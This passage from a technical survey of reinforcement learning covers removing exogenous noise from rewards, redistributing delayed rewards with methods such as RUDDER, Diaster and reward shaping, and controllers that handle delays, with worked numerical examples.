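The reward must be a sum of two parts, $r = r_{\text{exo}}(x) + r_{\text{end}}(e,x,a)$. The algorithm uses recorded transitions to fit a regression that predicts the reward from $x$ alone. It then subtracts the prediction from each new reward and trains the controller on the remainder.

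Suppose the regression predicts that the heating controller's charge will be 1.20 euros for an hour at −5 degrees outdoors and 0.60 euros for an hour at +10 degrees. If the actual charges are 1.10 euros in the cold hour and 0.70 euros in the mild hour, the rewards are +0.10 and −0.10. The controller gets a higher reward in the cold hour, despite the higher charge, because it did better than usual for that weather.

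Dietterich and colleagues prove that any optimal policy for the reduced problem is also optimal for the original one. The proof works backwards from the last step. At each step, the best achievable value is

$$\max_a \left\{\, m_{\text{exo}}(x) + m_{\text{end}}(e,x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{exo}}(x') + V_{\text{end}}(e',x')\right] \right\}$$

where m stands for the mean reward. The action appears in neither exogenous term, because it affects neither $m_{\text{exo}}(x)$ nor the next x. Both terms can therefore move outside the maximum, which leaves

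$$V(e,x) = V_{\text{exo}}(x) + V_{\text{end}}(e,x)$$

The exogenous value is the same under every policy, so only the endogenous value matters when choosing actions.

This step fails if the exogenous variable multiplies the reward. Suppose the phone network can use a spare channel for only one hour, either now, when it has 100 users, or in the next hour, when it will have 1,000. In either hour, the channel would reduce the share of users with low bandwidth by 5 percentage points. If the reward counts affected users, waiting spares 50 users instead of 5. If the designer removes the effect of demand by dividing each reward by the number of users, the two hours look equally good, and a controller that discounts future rewards will use the channel immediately.

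Subtraction would not have caused this mistake. The endogenous part of the reward may also depend on the exogenous variables x, so a designer can subtract any function of x without changing which policy is best. A poor regression therefore removes less noise but leaves the best policy the same, as long as the variables are exogenous.

The theorem also assumes a fixed number of steps. Suppose the weather contributes −2 to every hour's reward, the controller's work contributes +1, and the controller can end the episode at any time. Under the original reward, the controller should end the episode immediately, because each further hour lowers the total by 1. Once the weather's contribution is subtracted, each further hour raises the total by 1, so the controller should continue.

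Removing the exogenous part of the reward does not mean removing x from the policy's inputs. Both $r_{\text{end}}$ and the next endogenous state can depend on x, as in this example with two water temperatures:

| Weather | Charge at 50 degrees | Charge at 35 degrees | Average charge | Remainder at 50 degrees | Remainder at 35 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
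| Mild | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

A controller that receives the outdoor temperature picks 50 degrees in cold weather and 35 in mild weather. If cold and mild weather are equally common, its average charge is 0.80 euros. Without the outdoor temperature, the best it can do is always pick 50 degrees, which raises the average to 0.90 euros. Dietterich and colleagues gave every controller in their experiments the full state and varied only the reward.

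### When removal reduces the noise

Let $B_x$ be the exogenous return and $B_e$ the endogenous return under a fixed policy. The variance of the full return is

$$\mathrm{Var}(B_x + B_e) = \mathrm{Var}(B_x) + \mathrm{Var}(B_e) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x, B_e)$$

After removal, only $\mathrm{Var}(B_e)$ is left. Removal therefore reduces the variance exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}(B_x) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x, B_e) > 0$$

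If the endogenous return tends to be low when the exogenous return is high, their covariance is negative and they partly cancel. Removing the exogenous return can then leave a return with higher variance than the original total.

Two hypothetical houses each have two equally likely kinds of week. In House A, the exogenous part of the reward is a basic heating cost that depends only on the weather. In House B, it is the income from solar panels, which is higher in clear, cold weeks, when heating also costs more.

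| House and week | Exogenous return | Endogenous return | Full return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House A, cold | −30 | −12 | −42 |
| House A, mild | −10 | −8 | −18 |
| House B, clear and cold | +6 | −20 | −14 |
| House B, dull and mild | +2 | −16 | −14 |

In House A, the exogenous variance is 100 and the covariance is 20, so the sum in the condition is 100 + 2(20) = 140. Removing the exogenous reward lowers the variance of the return from 144 to 4. In House B, the exogenous variance is 4 and the covariance is −4, so the sum is 4 + 2(−4) = −4. The full return never varies, and removing the panel income raises the variance from 0 to 4.

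The number of trials needed to evaluate a policy is proportional to the variance, so removing the part of the reward the controller cannot influence cuts the number of weeks needed in House A to one thirty-sixth. In House B, removing it raises the number from one week to more than one. Dietterich and colleagues argue that how hard it is to learn a value function or a policy gradient is closely related to how hard it is to evaluate a policy.

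They also give recursive formulas for the variance and covariance, so a designer with a model of the system can check the condition in every state. If the exogenous reward averages zero in every state, the covariance is zero and removing it always helps. The 2026 revision drops the condition and relies on the observation that the endogenous reward typically has less variance.

A regression on the total reward avoids the harm in House B. Both kinds of week have a full return of −14, so a regression on the weather would subtract the same constant from each and leave the variance at zero. In House A, it would subtract −42 and −18, removing even the part of the controller's own costs that the weather explains. A least-squares fit cannot increase the variance of single rewards in the data it was fitted to, but it can increase the variance of the return, because the remainder at one step may be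 correlated with the exogenous variables at another.

### Finding the exogenous variables

A designer can often list the exogenous variables, such as outdoor temperature for a house. But sometimes each measurement mixes exogenous and endogenous influences, and an algorithm has to find combinations of measurements that the controller does not affect. Both papers look for linear combinations, $x = W^{\top}s$, and treat the rest of the state as endogenous.

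The test is whether the action a and the endogenous variables e help to predict the next x once the current x is known. In principle, the measure to use is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if they add nothing. Because this is hard to optimise, Dietterich and colleagues use a partial correlation instead. They subtract whatever a linear function of the current x can predict from the next x, do the same for e and a, and measure how strongly the remainders are correlated. In most of their experiments, a combination passed if this measure was below 0.05.

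They propose two search algorithms, which the later paper develops under the names GRDS and SRAS:

- GRDS, the global rank-descending scheme, starts by assuming that all d dimensions of the state are exogenous. It finds the set of d combinations with the lowest partial correlation, and if that set fails the test, it tries d − 1, and so on. The first set that passes is the largest, so it should contain every smaller one. The search may have to solve d large optimisation problems.
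- SRAS, the stepwise rank-ascending scheme, starts with none and looks for one combination at a time, each at right angles to those it has already tried. To keep each search small, it initially tests only for an effect of the action. It then adds the combination only if it also passes the full test, which includes the endogenous variables.

The stepwise search assumes that the next value of each new variable depends only on its current value and on variables found earlier. The time of day can violate this assumption because engineers often encode the hour as a sine and a cosine, and predicting the next value of either requires both. In the 2018 version of the algorithm, the first one the search tries fails the full test because the other still counts as endogenous, and the search never tries the first one again. GRDS can accept the sine and cosine as a pair.

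Mistaking an endogenous variable for an exogenous one is worse than missing an exogenous variable, which only leaves some noise in the reward. For example, if the room temperature passes the test for exogenous variables, the regression removes the penalty for cold rooms from the reward, and the controller is no longer rewarded for heating them.

A partial correlation detects only linear effects, so it can miss an action's effect if the action makes the next temperature more variable without changing its average. It can also miss effects if the recorded actions hardly vary, because the data then contain little evidence of what the actions do. Dietterich and colleagues leave open how best to explore to find the split. The later paper proves that its search algorithms are correct when the variables are mixed linearly, but this does not guarantee that a finite data set will reveal every effect.

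### Results on the phone network and on artificial problems

For the phone network, Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator by joining segments of hourly data, recorded from 105 cells over five days, into new sequences. The state had five features, including the number of active users and the quality of the channel, and the reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. The controller used Q-learning with a small neural network and a discount factor of 0.95.

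With that part of the reward removed, the controller converged in 165 steps with either search algorithm. After the same number of steps, a controller trained on the full reward had achieved 73% as much improvement over the manufacturer's recommended setting. It needed another 90 steps to catch up, so removing that part of the reward made training about 1.5 times as fast.

The other 2018 experiments used artificial problems, in which the researchers could also train an "oracle" on the true endogenous reward.

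| Problem | Result compared with Q-learning on the full reward |
|---|---|
| Driving through a road network with random traffic | much faster with both searches, and as good as the oracle |
| 5 state variables, 3 of them exogenous | much faster with both searches, and nearly as fast as the oracle |
| 30 state variables, 15 of them exogenous | substantially better with both searches; the global search beat the oracle |
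| 2 state variables with negatively correlated rewards | about the same with both searches; the oracle was slower |

The road network was a favourable test. Traffic added random amounts to the reward with a long-run standard deviation of about 2.3, while driving a road that took 3 time units earned only 0.33. Traffic also affected every road equally, so the best route never depended on it. A real driver needs to know where the traffic is, so traffic must remain an input even after its average effect is removed.

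The last problem in the table tested the covariance condition. The exogenous return had a variance of 0.235, and twice the covariance was −0.388, so the theory predicted that removing the exogenous reward would slow learning, and the oracle did learn more slowly. Controllers that had to find the split themselves learned about as fast as the full-reward controller. Dietterich and colleagues concluded that the searches had found exogenous state the researchers had not known about. The regression may also have helped, because it fits the total reward and can therefore remove the part of the endogenous reward that x predicts, whereas the oracle subtracts only the true exogenous reward. The same effect could explain how the global search beat the oracle on the 30-variable problem. On that problem and the negatively correlated one, Q-learning had to run much longer to find the optimal policy.

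The later paper replaces Q-learning with PPO and uses artificial problems with 5 to 70 state variables. It tests GRDS, SRAS and a simplified version of GRDS while the controller is learning, and reports substantial speed-ups. Its experiments include nonlinear rewards and dynamics, but it lists the linear projection and the additive reward as limitations.

How much a nonlinear reward matters depends on its shape. In the negatively correlated problem, the exogenous reward was $\exp(-|x+3|/5)$, but x usually stayed close enough to zero that the reward was nearly linear. A straight line explains about 98% of its variance, so the problem hardly tests the linear regression. But suppose a building needs heating when it is colder than 18 degrees outdoors and cooling when it is warmer, and both are equally common and expensive. The best straight line through the costs is flat, so the regression removes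 nothing. Using the distance from 18 degrees as the input would fix this. The phone network is better evidence that the method can work outside an exactly linear system, since its data came from real customers.

### Rewards that depend on earlier weather

The regression predicts each reward from the exogenous variables at the same step. If a heating charge arrives six hours late, the charge that arrives at 8:00 depends on the weather at 2:00, but the regression uses the temperature at 8:00.

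The subtraction can still remove some of the noise, because weather changes gradually. Suppose the correlation between outdoor temperatures is multiplied by 0.9 for each hour between them, as for the exogenous variable in the negatively correlated problem. The current temperature then explains 81% of the weather's effect on a charge that is one hour late, 28% at six hours and 0.6% at 24 hours. The loss is smaller for a return that covers many days, since both sums include most of the same weather, and the subtraction then removes about 78% of the weather's variance at a delay of six hours and 15% at 24 hours. The best policy stays the same in every case, because the algorithm still subtracts a function of exogenous variables.

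Other work on exogenous inputs adds past inputs to the state. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) adds the last m values of the exogenous process when the process depends on them. *Reinforcement Learning under External Influence* (2023) adds all past external events and proves that, under its assumptions, a policy using only a long enough recent history can be as close to optimal as required. Sinclair and colleagues also keep every past input, so their rewards can depend on earlier weather, but they assume the designer already knows the reward function. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by assuming each reward arrives with the state it belongs to. None of these works estimates and removes the exogenous part of a late reward.

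The additive theorem still applies if the designer replaces x with a list of its current and past values, because that list is exogenous whenever x is. With a known delay of six hours, the regression only needs the temperature from six hours earlier. The policy needs that temperature as an input only if it also helps to choose the next setting. Subtracting the temperature's effect does not show which setting caused the rest of the charge, so the state still needs a record of recent settings and conditions.

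If the delay is unknown or varies, the regression needs every lag up to the longest plausible one. Ten weather variables with 24 lags each give 240 inputs. A regression with that many inputs would appear to explain about 24% of the variance in 1,000 independent rewards even if they were unrelated to the weather. The designer therefore has to fit it on one set of data and check it on another. The lags need not enlarge the search for exogenous variables, because the algorithm can first identify those variables among the current measurements and then add their past values.

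The search can also go wrong when physical effects are slow. Suppose the water temperature takes three hours to affect the room, and the state does not record the heat moving through the floor. If the exploratory settings are random, the latest setting does not help predict the next room temperature. Both algorithms may then classify the room temperature as exogenous and remove the comfort penalty. Adding the last few settings to the state as endogenous variables would let the algorithms detect the connection.

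In the worst case, adding lags can make learning much slower. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* proves that the leading terms of the achievable regret depend on the number of exogenous states, and that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general. With ten temperature bands, keeping the current value and six past ones gives ten million exogenous states. A linear regression needs just seven coefficients and an intercept, but only because it assumes that each hour's weather adds a separate amount to the charge.

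Trimponias and Dietterich also list the need for frequent rewards as a limitation, which matters when the utility bills once a day. Thirty days of bills are too few to estimate a coefficient for each of the 24 hours. If each degree of cold costs the same at any hour, the designer can regress the bill on the day's average temperature, which needs one coefficient and an intercept. Subtracting that prediction removes much of the weather's effect from the bill, but the controller still receives one number for 24 settings.

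## Dividing a final reward among the steps that earned it

After a designer subtracts the weather's effect from a daily heating bill, the controller still has to learn which of the 24 settings kept the rest of the bill low. Reward redistribution addresses this by replacing a late reward with earlier partial rewards that have the same total. The best-known method, RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards), trains a network to predict an episode's return from its states and actions, then calculates how much each step contributed to the prediction.

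### Paying for changes in a prediction

RUDDER's network predicts the final return after every step, and the algorithm gives each step a reward equal to the change in that prediction. Suppose a greenhouse controller acts once a week for five weeks and receives one reward when the grower sells the crop.

| Week | Event | Predicted return | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller waters the seedlings | 5 | 5 |
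| 2 | Nothing unusual | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | The controller feeds the plants at the right time | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | Nothing unusual | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | A storm breaks the roof | 2 | −7 |

The rewards assigned to the steps add up to 2, the crop's sale price. The first reward is measured from zero, so it mostly reflects what an ordinary season earns rather than what the watering contributed. If the last prediction had been 3, the algorithm would have added a final reward of −1 to correct the total.

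Suppose storms hit 30% of seasons, whatever the controller does, and this crop would have sold for 12 without one. The prediction of 9 is then right on average, because 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9. The reward for week 5 is −7 with a storm and +3 without one, averaging zero, and the reward for feeding in week 3 is 4 either way. Under the original reward, the return after feeding would be 2 or 12, depending on the weather.

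RUDDER moves the storm's effect to week 5 but does not remove it. If the state shows the storm, every action available that week has the same 7 subtracted, so the controller can still compare them fairly. Otherwise, the subtracted 7 is noise.

If the learning algorithm adds up later payments, the storm again affects the credit that earlier actions receive. From week 3 onward, the payments total −3 in a stormy season and 7 in a calm one, which are the original returns minus the earlier prediction of 5. For an agent that learns from full returns, redistribution therefore only subtracts a baseline. To benefit more, the agent has to judge an action mainly by the payment for that action, which works only if the predictions are good.

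### What the theorems guarantee

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, for finite episodes without discounting, redistributing the reward keeps the same optimal policies if it preserves the total of every episode, because every policy then keeps the same expected return. This holds even if the network is badly trained, provided the final correction makes up any difference from the original total.

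They call a redistribution optimal if, after any action, the expected sum of all later payments is zero. Let $p_t$ be the payment at step t, and let $q_t$ be the Q-value, under the original reward, of the action taken there. If the original reward comes only at the end, the redistribution is optimal exactly when the average payment, given the current and previous states and actions, equals the change in this Q-value:

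$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = q_t - q_{t-1}$$

Such payments are generally not Markov. Suppose an action in some state has a Q-value of 5. If the previous Q-value was 9, the payment is −4, and if it was 2, the payment is +3, although the current state and action are the same. Averaging over these different histories gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid s_t, a_t] = q_t - \psi(s_t)$$

The offset ψ depends on the state but not on the action, so it doesn't affect how the actions rank. The agent can therefore rank them by averaging the redistributed reward that immediately follows each one, without bootstrapping. Using data from an older policy changes only the offset, as long as the predictions are correct for the current policy.

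With discounting, the redistributed rewards may no longer equal the original reward in total. In the greenhouse example with γ = 0.9, they are worth 5 + 3.24 − 4.59 = 3.65 at the start, while the original reward of 2 in week 5 is worth 1.31. This difference does no harm if the redistribution is optimal, because the expected future rewards are then zero, leaving nothing to discount. But if the predictions are imperfect, an agent that discounts may prefer an early gain followed by a larger loss.

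A redistribution can be optimal for only one policy. Suppose opening a door gives a reward of 1, but only to an agent that has picked up a key. If the agent opens the door in 10% of the episodes in which it has the key, the redistribution gives 0.1 for picking up the key and 0.9 for opening the door. Once the agent opens the door in 90% of those episodes, the redistribution gives 0.9 for the key and 0.1 for the door. The rewards therefore change while the agent is learning from them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove because learning can settle at stable points that don't correspond to one.

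The same dependence on the policy limits RUDDER in tasks that need a long sequence of correct actions. On the combination lock, it failed at 15 steps. An untrained agent rarely completes the sequence, so even a perfect prediction of the final reward would hardly rise after the first correct step.

### Training the predictor

A network can predict the return perfectly and still assign the reward to the wrong steps. By week 5, the state of the greenhouse includes the size of the plants, so the network could predict the sale price from that alone. It would then assign the whole reward to week 5 and none to the feeding in week 3. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away".

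Their remedy is to give the network the differences between successive states. If the state has a bit that records whether the agent holds a key, that bit stays on after the pickup, but its difference is nonzero only at the pickup. The network therefore has to store the pickup in memory to predict the final reward, and its prediction can change as soon as it does.

RUDDER predicts the return with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network whose memory cells can hold information for many steps. An ordinary feedforward network would predict the return separately from each state, and every change in its error would become a false reward. If two successive predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the reward calculated from their difference has an error with a standard deviation of 1.41. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, as they might when both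 predictions use the same memory, most of the error cancels and the standard deviation falls to 0.32.

The predictor also needs episodes with different returns, because it has nothing to learn if every episode earns zero. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored zero with and without RUDDER. For Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues kept up to 128 stretches of play in a "lessons buffer", favouring those with large prediction errors or unusual returns. They used the predictor only after the buffer held at least 32 samples and the returns had varied.

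Correlations in the data can also mislead the predictor. In the earlier comparison of water temperatures, 50 degrees cost an average of 0.10 euros an hour less than 35. But if an older policy used 50 degrees in 90% of cold hours and 35 degrees in 90% of mild hours, the recorded averages are 1.14 euros for 50 degrees and 0.52 for 35. A predictor that lacks the outdoor temperature would therefore assign the hotter setting 0.62 euros an hour more in costs. Correcting the total at the end doesn't help an agent that judges each setting by the amount assigned to it. Adding the outdoor temperature to the predictor's input solves the problem, but a designer can't add an influence that nobody recorded.

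### Tests on small tasks and Atari games

RUDDER's learning time hardly grew with the delay in The Choice, the task in which the first action selects a branch and random transitions follow. RUDDER needed an average of 3,520 episodes at a delay of 10 steps and 3,850 at 35 steps. At the longer delay, Monte Carlo learning needed 50,464 episodes and Q-learning with eligibility traces needed 383,422.

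In a grid task, the agent could collect small rewards by running from a bomb, or defuse it first for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. RUDDER was significantly faster than Monte Carlo learning, Q-learning with traces and Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible continuations. But according to the appendix, this task used the optimal redistribution, so the result may provide little evidence of how well a network can learn a redistribution.

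Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, using three random seeds for each version. They had tuned the settings for PPO alone, and they gave both versions RUDDER's exploration method. The version with RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. If RUDDER made no difference, it would lead on at least 29 of 52 games by chance about a quarter of the time, so the final-score count is weak evidence that it helps.

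The gains were much larger on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | Frames from first related action to reward | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

Bowling gives points at the end of a turn, but RUDDER rewarded the agent for steering the ball towards the pins. In Venture, RUDDER rewarded the agent for entering a room with treasure and for moving closer to the treasure.

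Skiing, which also has a late penalty, was not among the four. RUDDER made no difference there, scoring −29,978 compared with −29,977 for PPO, although convergent DQN later set a record on that game. Skiing's delay may have been too long for RUDDER's predictor, which worked on stretches of about 500 frames, longer than any of the four delays in the table.

RUDDER also roughly halved the final score on some games, from 32,383 to 15,068 on Hero and from 28,763 to 16,631 on Qbert. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most failures to the LSTM, which produced false rewards on Hero, overfitted to the first levels of Qbert, and suffered from explaining away on Double Dunk.

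The Atari version reduced the weight of the redistributed reward when the last prediction was inaccurate. At an error of one fifth of the maximum, the weight reached zero and the agent relied on the original reward. This safeguard checks only the predicted total, so it can't detect a network that predicts the total correctly but assigns reward to the wrong steps.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping is an older way to give an agent earlier feedback. It adds extra rewards to the original ones. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a potential Φ, such as minus the distance to a goal, and adds

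$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Without discounting, an agent that goes round in a circle returns to the same potential and gains nothing. Potential-based shaping therefore keeps the optimal policies, as redistribution does. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that it leaves the original reward at the end, so the agent may still have to carry that reward back through the whole episode.

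They tested this on Trace-Back, the task in which only the first two moves matter. The comparison included look-back advice, a form of shaping whose potential also depends on the action. All the potentials came from RUDDER's network. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to solve the task, with the best of three potentials for each shaping method.

| Method | Delay 6 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
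|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with traces | 14,720 | 44,017 | 186,874 |
| Standard reward shaping | 11,397 | 37,033 | 170,455 |
| Look-back advice | 4,036 | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| RUDDER | 996 | 1,186 | 1,049 |

Standard shaping helped only slightly, and look-back advice helped more, but both slowed down as the delay grew.

The two approaches can coincide, however. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which trains agents to hold conversations, combines them in one formula, without discounting:

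$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

The potential is zero before the first turn and at the end. If we use the greenhouse predictions for weeks 1 to 4 as potentials, the last payment is 2 + 0 − 9 = −7, and the other payments also match RUDDER's. The formula still includes the original reward, but the drop in potential offsets it. Shaping can therefore remove more or less of the delay, depending on the potential. The table compares only particular potentials and learning rules, so it doesn't show a limit on shaping in general.

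### Spreading the return over the episode

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) is the simplest successor to RUDDER. It gives every step of an episode equal credit for the return, without trying to identify the important steps. The reward for an action in a state is then the average return of all past episodes that contained this state and action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the greenhouse, every step of a stormy season gets low credit, including the feeding. The feeding stands out only after many seasons, when seasons that included it have a higher average return than seasons without it.

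The method needs no extra network. In the SAC version, the replay buffer stores each transition with its episode's return, and the critic averages over similar transitions as it learns.

Gangwani and colleagues illustrated the idea on a 50-by-50 grid. Each episode lasted 150 steps and gave a single reward at the end, based on the final distance to the goal. Over 15,000 episodes, sensible rewards emerged along the diagonal path from start to goal, and Q-learning did better with them than with the original reward. The rewards stayed imprecise in the far corners, which the agent didn't need to visit.

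Equal credit lacks RUDDER's guarantee about optimal policies, because the agent maximises a smoothed version of the original goal. This could matter when episodes vary in length. Suppose every successful episode has a return of 1, and each of its steps earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, a successful route of 100 steps would collect about 63, while one of 10 steps would collect less than 10, so the agent would learn to prefer the longer route. The grid episodes have a fixed length, so this problem can't occur there. The rewards also change as new episodes arrive, and Gangwani and colleagues support convergence only by analogy with another search method.

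Another approach is to fit one reward to each state and action so that the rewards in each episode add up to its return. This is a least-squares problem, much like the one in the theoretical methods that treat each interval's total as an equation. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* that the network has to process the whole episode to use a single return. They also point out that there are far more steps than returns, so many different divisions fit the data, and some give the agent little guidance.

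They therefore train the reward network on K randomly chosen steps out of T and scale up the sum:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_{\text{ep}} - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

where I is the random set of steps and $R_{\text{ep}}$ is the episode's return. Ren and colleagues prove that this loss equals the full least-squares loss plus a penalty on how much the rewards vary within an episode:

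$$T^2\;\mathrm{Var}\left[\hat r\right]\;\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)$$

Suppose only the third step of a four-step episode earns anything, so the rewards are 0, 0, 4 and 0. With K = 2, a random pair of steps includes the third step half the time, so the scaled sum is either 8 or 0. Its average is 4, which is correct, but the squared error is always 16. If each step were instead assigned a reward of 1, every pair would give a scaled sum of 4 and no error. The penalty therefore favours an even division even when one step earned the whole reward, and evidence from other episodes has to outweigh it for the correct division to be learned.

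With K = 1 and episodes of equal length, the method reduces to equal credit, and with K = T the penalty disappears. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the penalty at K = 50 is about 2% as strong as at K = 1. Ren and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier methods on simulated robots that received only a final reward, and found that the penalty was crucial to those improvements.

### Cutting an episode in two

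In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) train a recurrent network to assign values to stretches of an episode. They cut the episode at a random point and require the values of the two parts to add up to the return. A step's reward is the value of the episode up to and including that step, minus the value up to the step before. A 1,000-step episode has 999 possible cuts, each giving a different training equation with the same return.

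Like RUDDER's redistributed rewards, these differences depend on history. A second network therefore learns their average for each state and action, and the agent trains on that average. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the return is a sum of hidden per-step rewards, the resulting Q-values nearly equal the true ones plus an offset that depends only on the state. When they removed the second network, performance fell on all four robots they tested, which is evidence that history-dependent rewards can harm an ordinary agent.

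In tests by its developers on seven simulated control tasks, Diaster clearly beat RUDDER on every task. It learned faster than equal credit and randomised return decomposition on most tasks, but did slightly worse than both on HumanoidStandup. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, with a reward only at the end. Each result comes from five random seeds.

Performance also depended on the number of cuts, with one or five working best on the four tasks in this test. Neither zero cuts nor a cut after every step gave acceptable performance. With no cuts, the network only predicts the return, and nothing in its training favors a sensible division of it. The method becomes ordinary least squares when there is a cut after every step, so it can't use the order of events.

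Most of these robots earn their hidden reward a little at a time, by moving forward at every step. Such tasks suit methods that spread the credit across many steps, so RUDDER's poor results on them don't contradict its advantage in tasks where one or two actions decide the outcome. For the same reason, the robot scores of Tang and colleagues, whose best method also spread the credit, don't show that spreading works best in those other tasks.

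Changing rewards are a particular problem for agents with a replay buffer, because a reward calculated early in training may later be wrong. Diaster stores the episodes and recalculates the reward whenever the agent draws a transition. This keeps the rewards up to date, but the critic's targets still move as the reward network learns.

### Looking for causes

Some methods try to credit a step only if it caused the outcome. One is counterfactual Shapley credit assignment, the simulator-based method that solved longer combination locks than RUDDER. Other methods work from recorded episodes. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) describes one of these, COCOA, which estimates how much an action contributed to the rewarding event, such as picking up a treasure, instead of to the exact state in which the event happened. This reduces false credit but requires a learned model of what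 would have happened otherwise.

Selvakumar's own method, published in October 2026, uses a statistical test instead. It counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. If the rate differs clearly between actions, the method classifies that part as controlled. It ignores parts that change at random and "bookmarks" the situations in which a controlled part can change. It then averages the full returns for each bookmark and action.

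The test task has one decision. The agent sees a watch from one of four brands and chooses whether to repair it. A repaired watch sells 50 steps later, after random transport costs that the agent can't influence. On average, repairing gains 3.5 for two of the brands and loses 1.5 for the other two, while the transport costs vary with a standard deviation of about 11.

Over 20 random seeds, the method needed an average of 1,532 episodes to make the right decision 95% of the time, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. One run took 7,757 episodes, and the other 19 took between 1,196 and 1,221. The runs took this long largely because the method has to try each choice at least 60 times for each brand, or 480 times in total, and the success rate covers the last 750 episodes. The method classified all five parts of the state correctly in every run.

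Selvakumar also did not compare the method with a plain Monte Carlo table. Only the brand differs between episodes at the moment of the decision, so such a table would keep the same eight averages, one for each brand and choice. The experiment therefore shows that the method can identify a controlled variable and beat RUDDER on this task, but not that finding causes is better than simple averaging. The test would also be much harder to apply to a camera image, or to a system whose state responds only several steps after an action.

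Several other recent methods redistribute rewards for language models. *RREDCoT* (2026) divides a model's written reasoning into segments and applies RUDDER's condition for an optimal redistribution, so each segment's reward is the change in the expected final reward. The method can estimate these expectations from a small set of correct answers, if one is known. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward from an event to the earlier events cited in an explanation of why it happened, then from those events to their own causes, keeping the total unchanged. This removes the preference for recent actions, but the credit can only be as accurate as the explanations.

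Selvakumar also adapted bookmarking to a language model that completes tasks in simulated apps. The statistical test is impractical there, so the method bookmarks every step that changes data in an app. It gives more weight to bookmarked steps whose output resembles the final output. The success rate at the end of training was 46%, compared with 35% for the standard method, but Selvakumar ran each version only once. If these rates come from the 48 attempts in the logged batch, they correspond to 22 and 17 successes, a difference of about one standard error.

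## Controllers for physical systems with delays and disturbances

A physical system rarely has just one kind of delay. The heating controller may receive its charge six hours late, its thermometer lags behind the room, and the heat pump takes time to respond to a command. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) delayed rewards, observations and actions separately on the same tasks, so readers can compare the harm each delay does.

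### Late rewards compared with late actions and observations

The experiments used two agents, D4PG and DMPO. D4PG is a version of DDPG with multi-step returns, prioritised replay and a critic that predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single value. DMPO gives more weight to actions with high estimated values and trains a stochastic policy to imitate them. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body walk. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds, and the scores are averages over the last 100 episodes.

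Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed actions or observations by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100. Delaying actions lowered the return quickly, and delaying observations had a similar effect. On most tasks, the return dropped significantly only when rewards arrived 100 steps late. The exception was the humanoid, whose performance also fell quickly with late rewards. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that it is harder to tell which action earned a reward on that task.

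Delayed actions and observations limit even a perfect controller, because it has to act on old information or wait for its commands to take effect. A delayed reward affects only learning, since a trained controller no longer needs it. Reward delays are also easier to handle in tasks such as walking, where the robot earns a reward at every step and one that arrives ten steps late usually still reflects the same gait. Learning would be much harder with a single reward at the end of each episode.

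The agents' settings also matter. Both critics could represent only values between −150 and 150, so their estimates could not grow without limit as DQN's can. The published settings list a look-ahead of 51 steps for D4PG, though this may be a misprint because it repeats the entry above it. If the number is correct, a reward 40 steps late would fall within the look-ahead, and D4PG could connect it to the action without bootstrapping.

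Several mild problems together did far more damage. The "easy" combination delayed actions and observations by 3 steps each and rewards by 10, and added noise, faulty sensors, irrelevant inputs and changes to the robot's body. The "medium" and "hard" versions raised the action and observation delays to 6 and 9 steps and the reward delay to 20 and 40. D4PG's average scores were:

| Task | No added problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
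|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

The agents had come close to their best scores with each of the easy problems alone. Part of the explanation may be that action and observation delays add up. With 3 steps of each, feedback on a command reaches the controller 6 steps late, and in the hard version 18 steps late. The experiment does not separate the effect of the delays from that of the noise and the faulty sensors.

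### Adding pending actions to the state

If the delay is constant and known, the standard remedy is to give the controller a record of its recent actions. With observations d steps late, the controller at step t knows the state from step t − d and everything it has done since. Together these form a new state:

$$I_t = (s_{t-d},\; a_{t-d},\; a_{t-d+1},\; \dots,\; a_{t-1})$$

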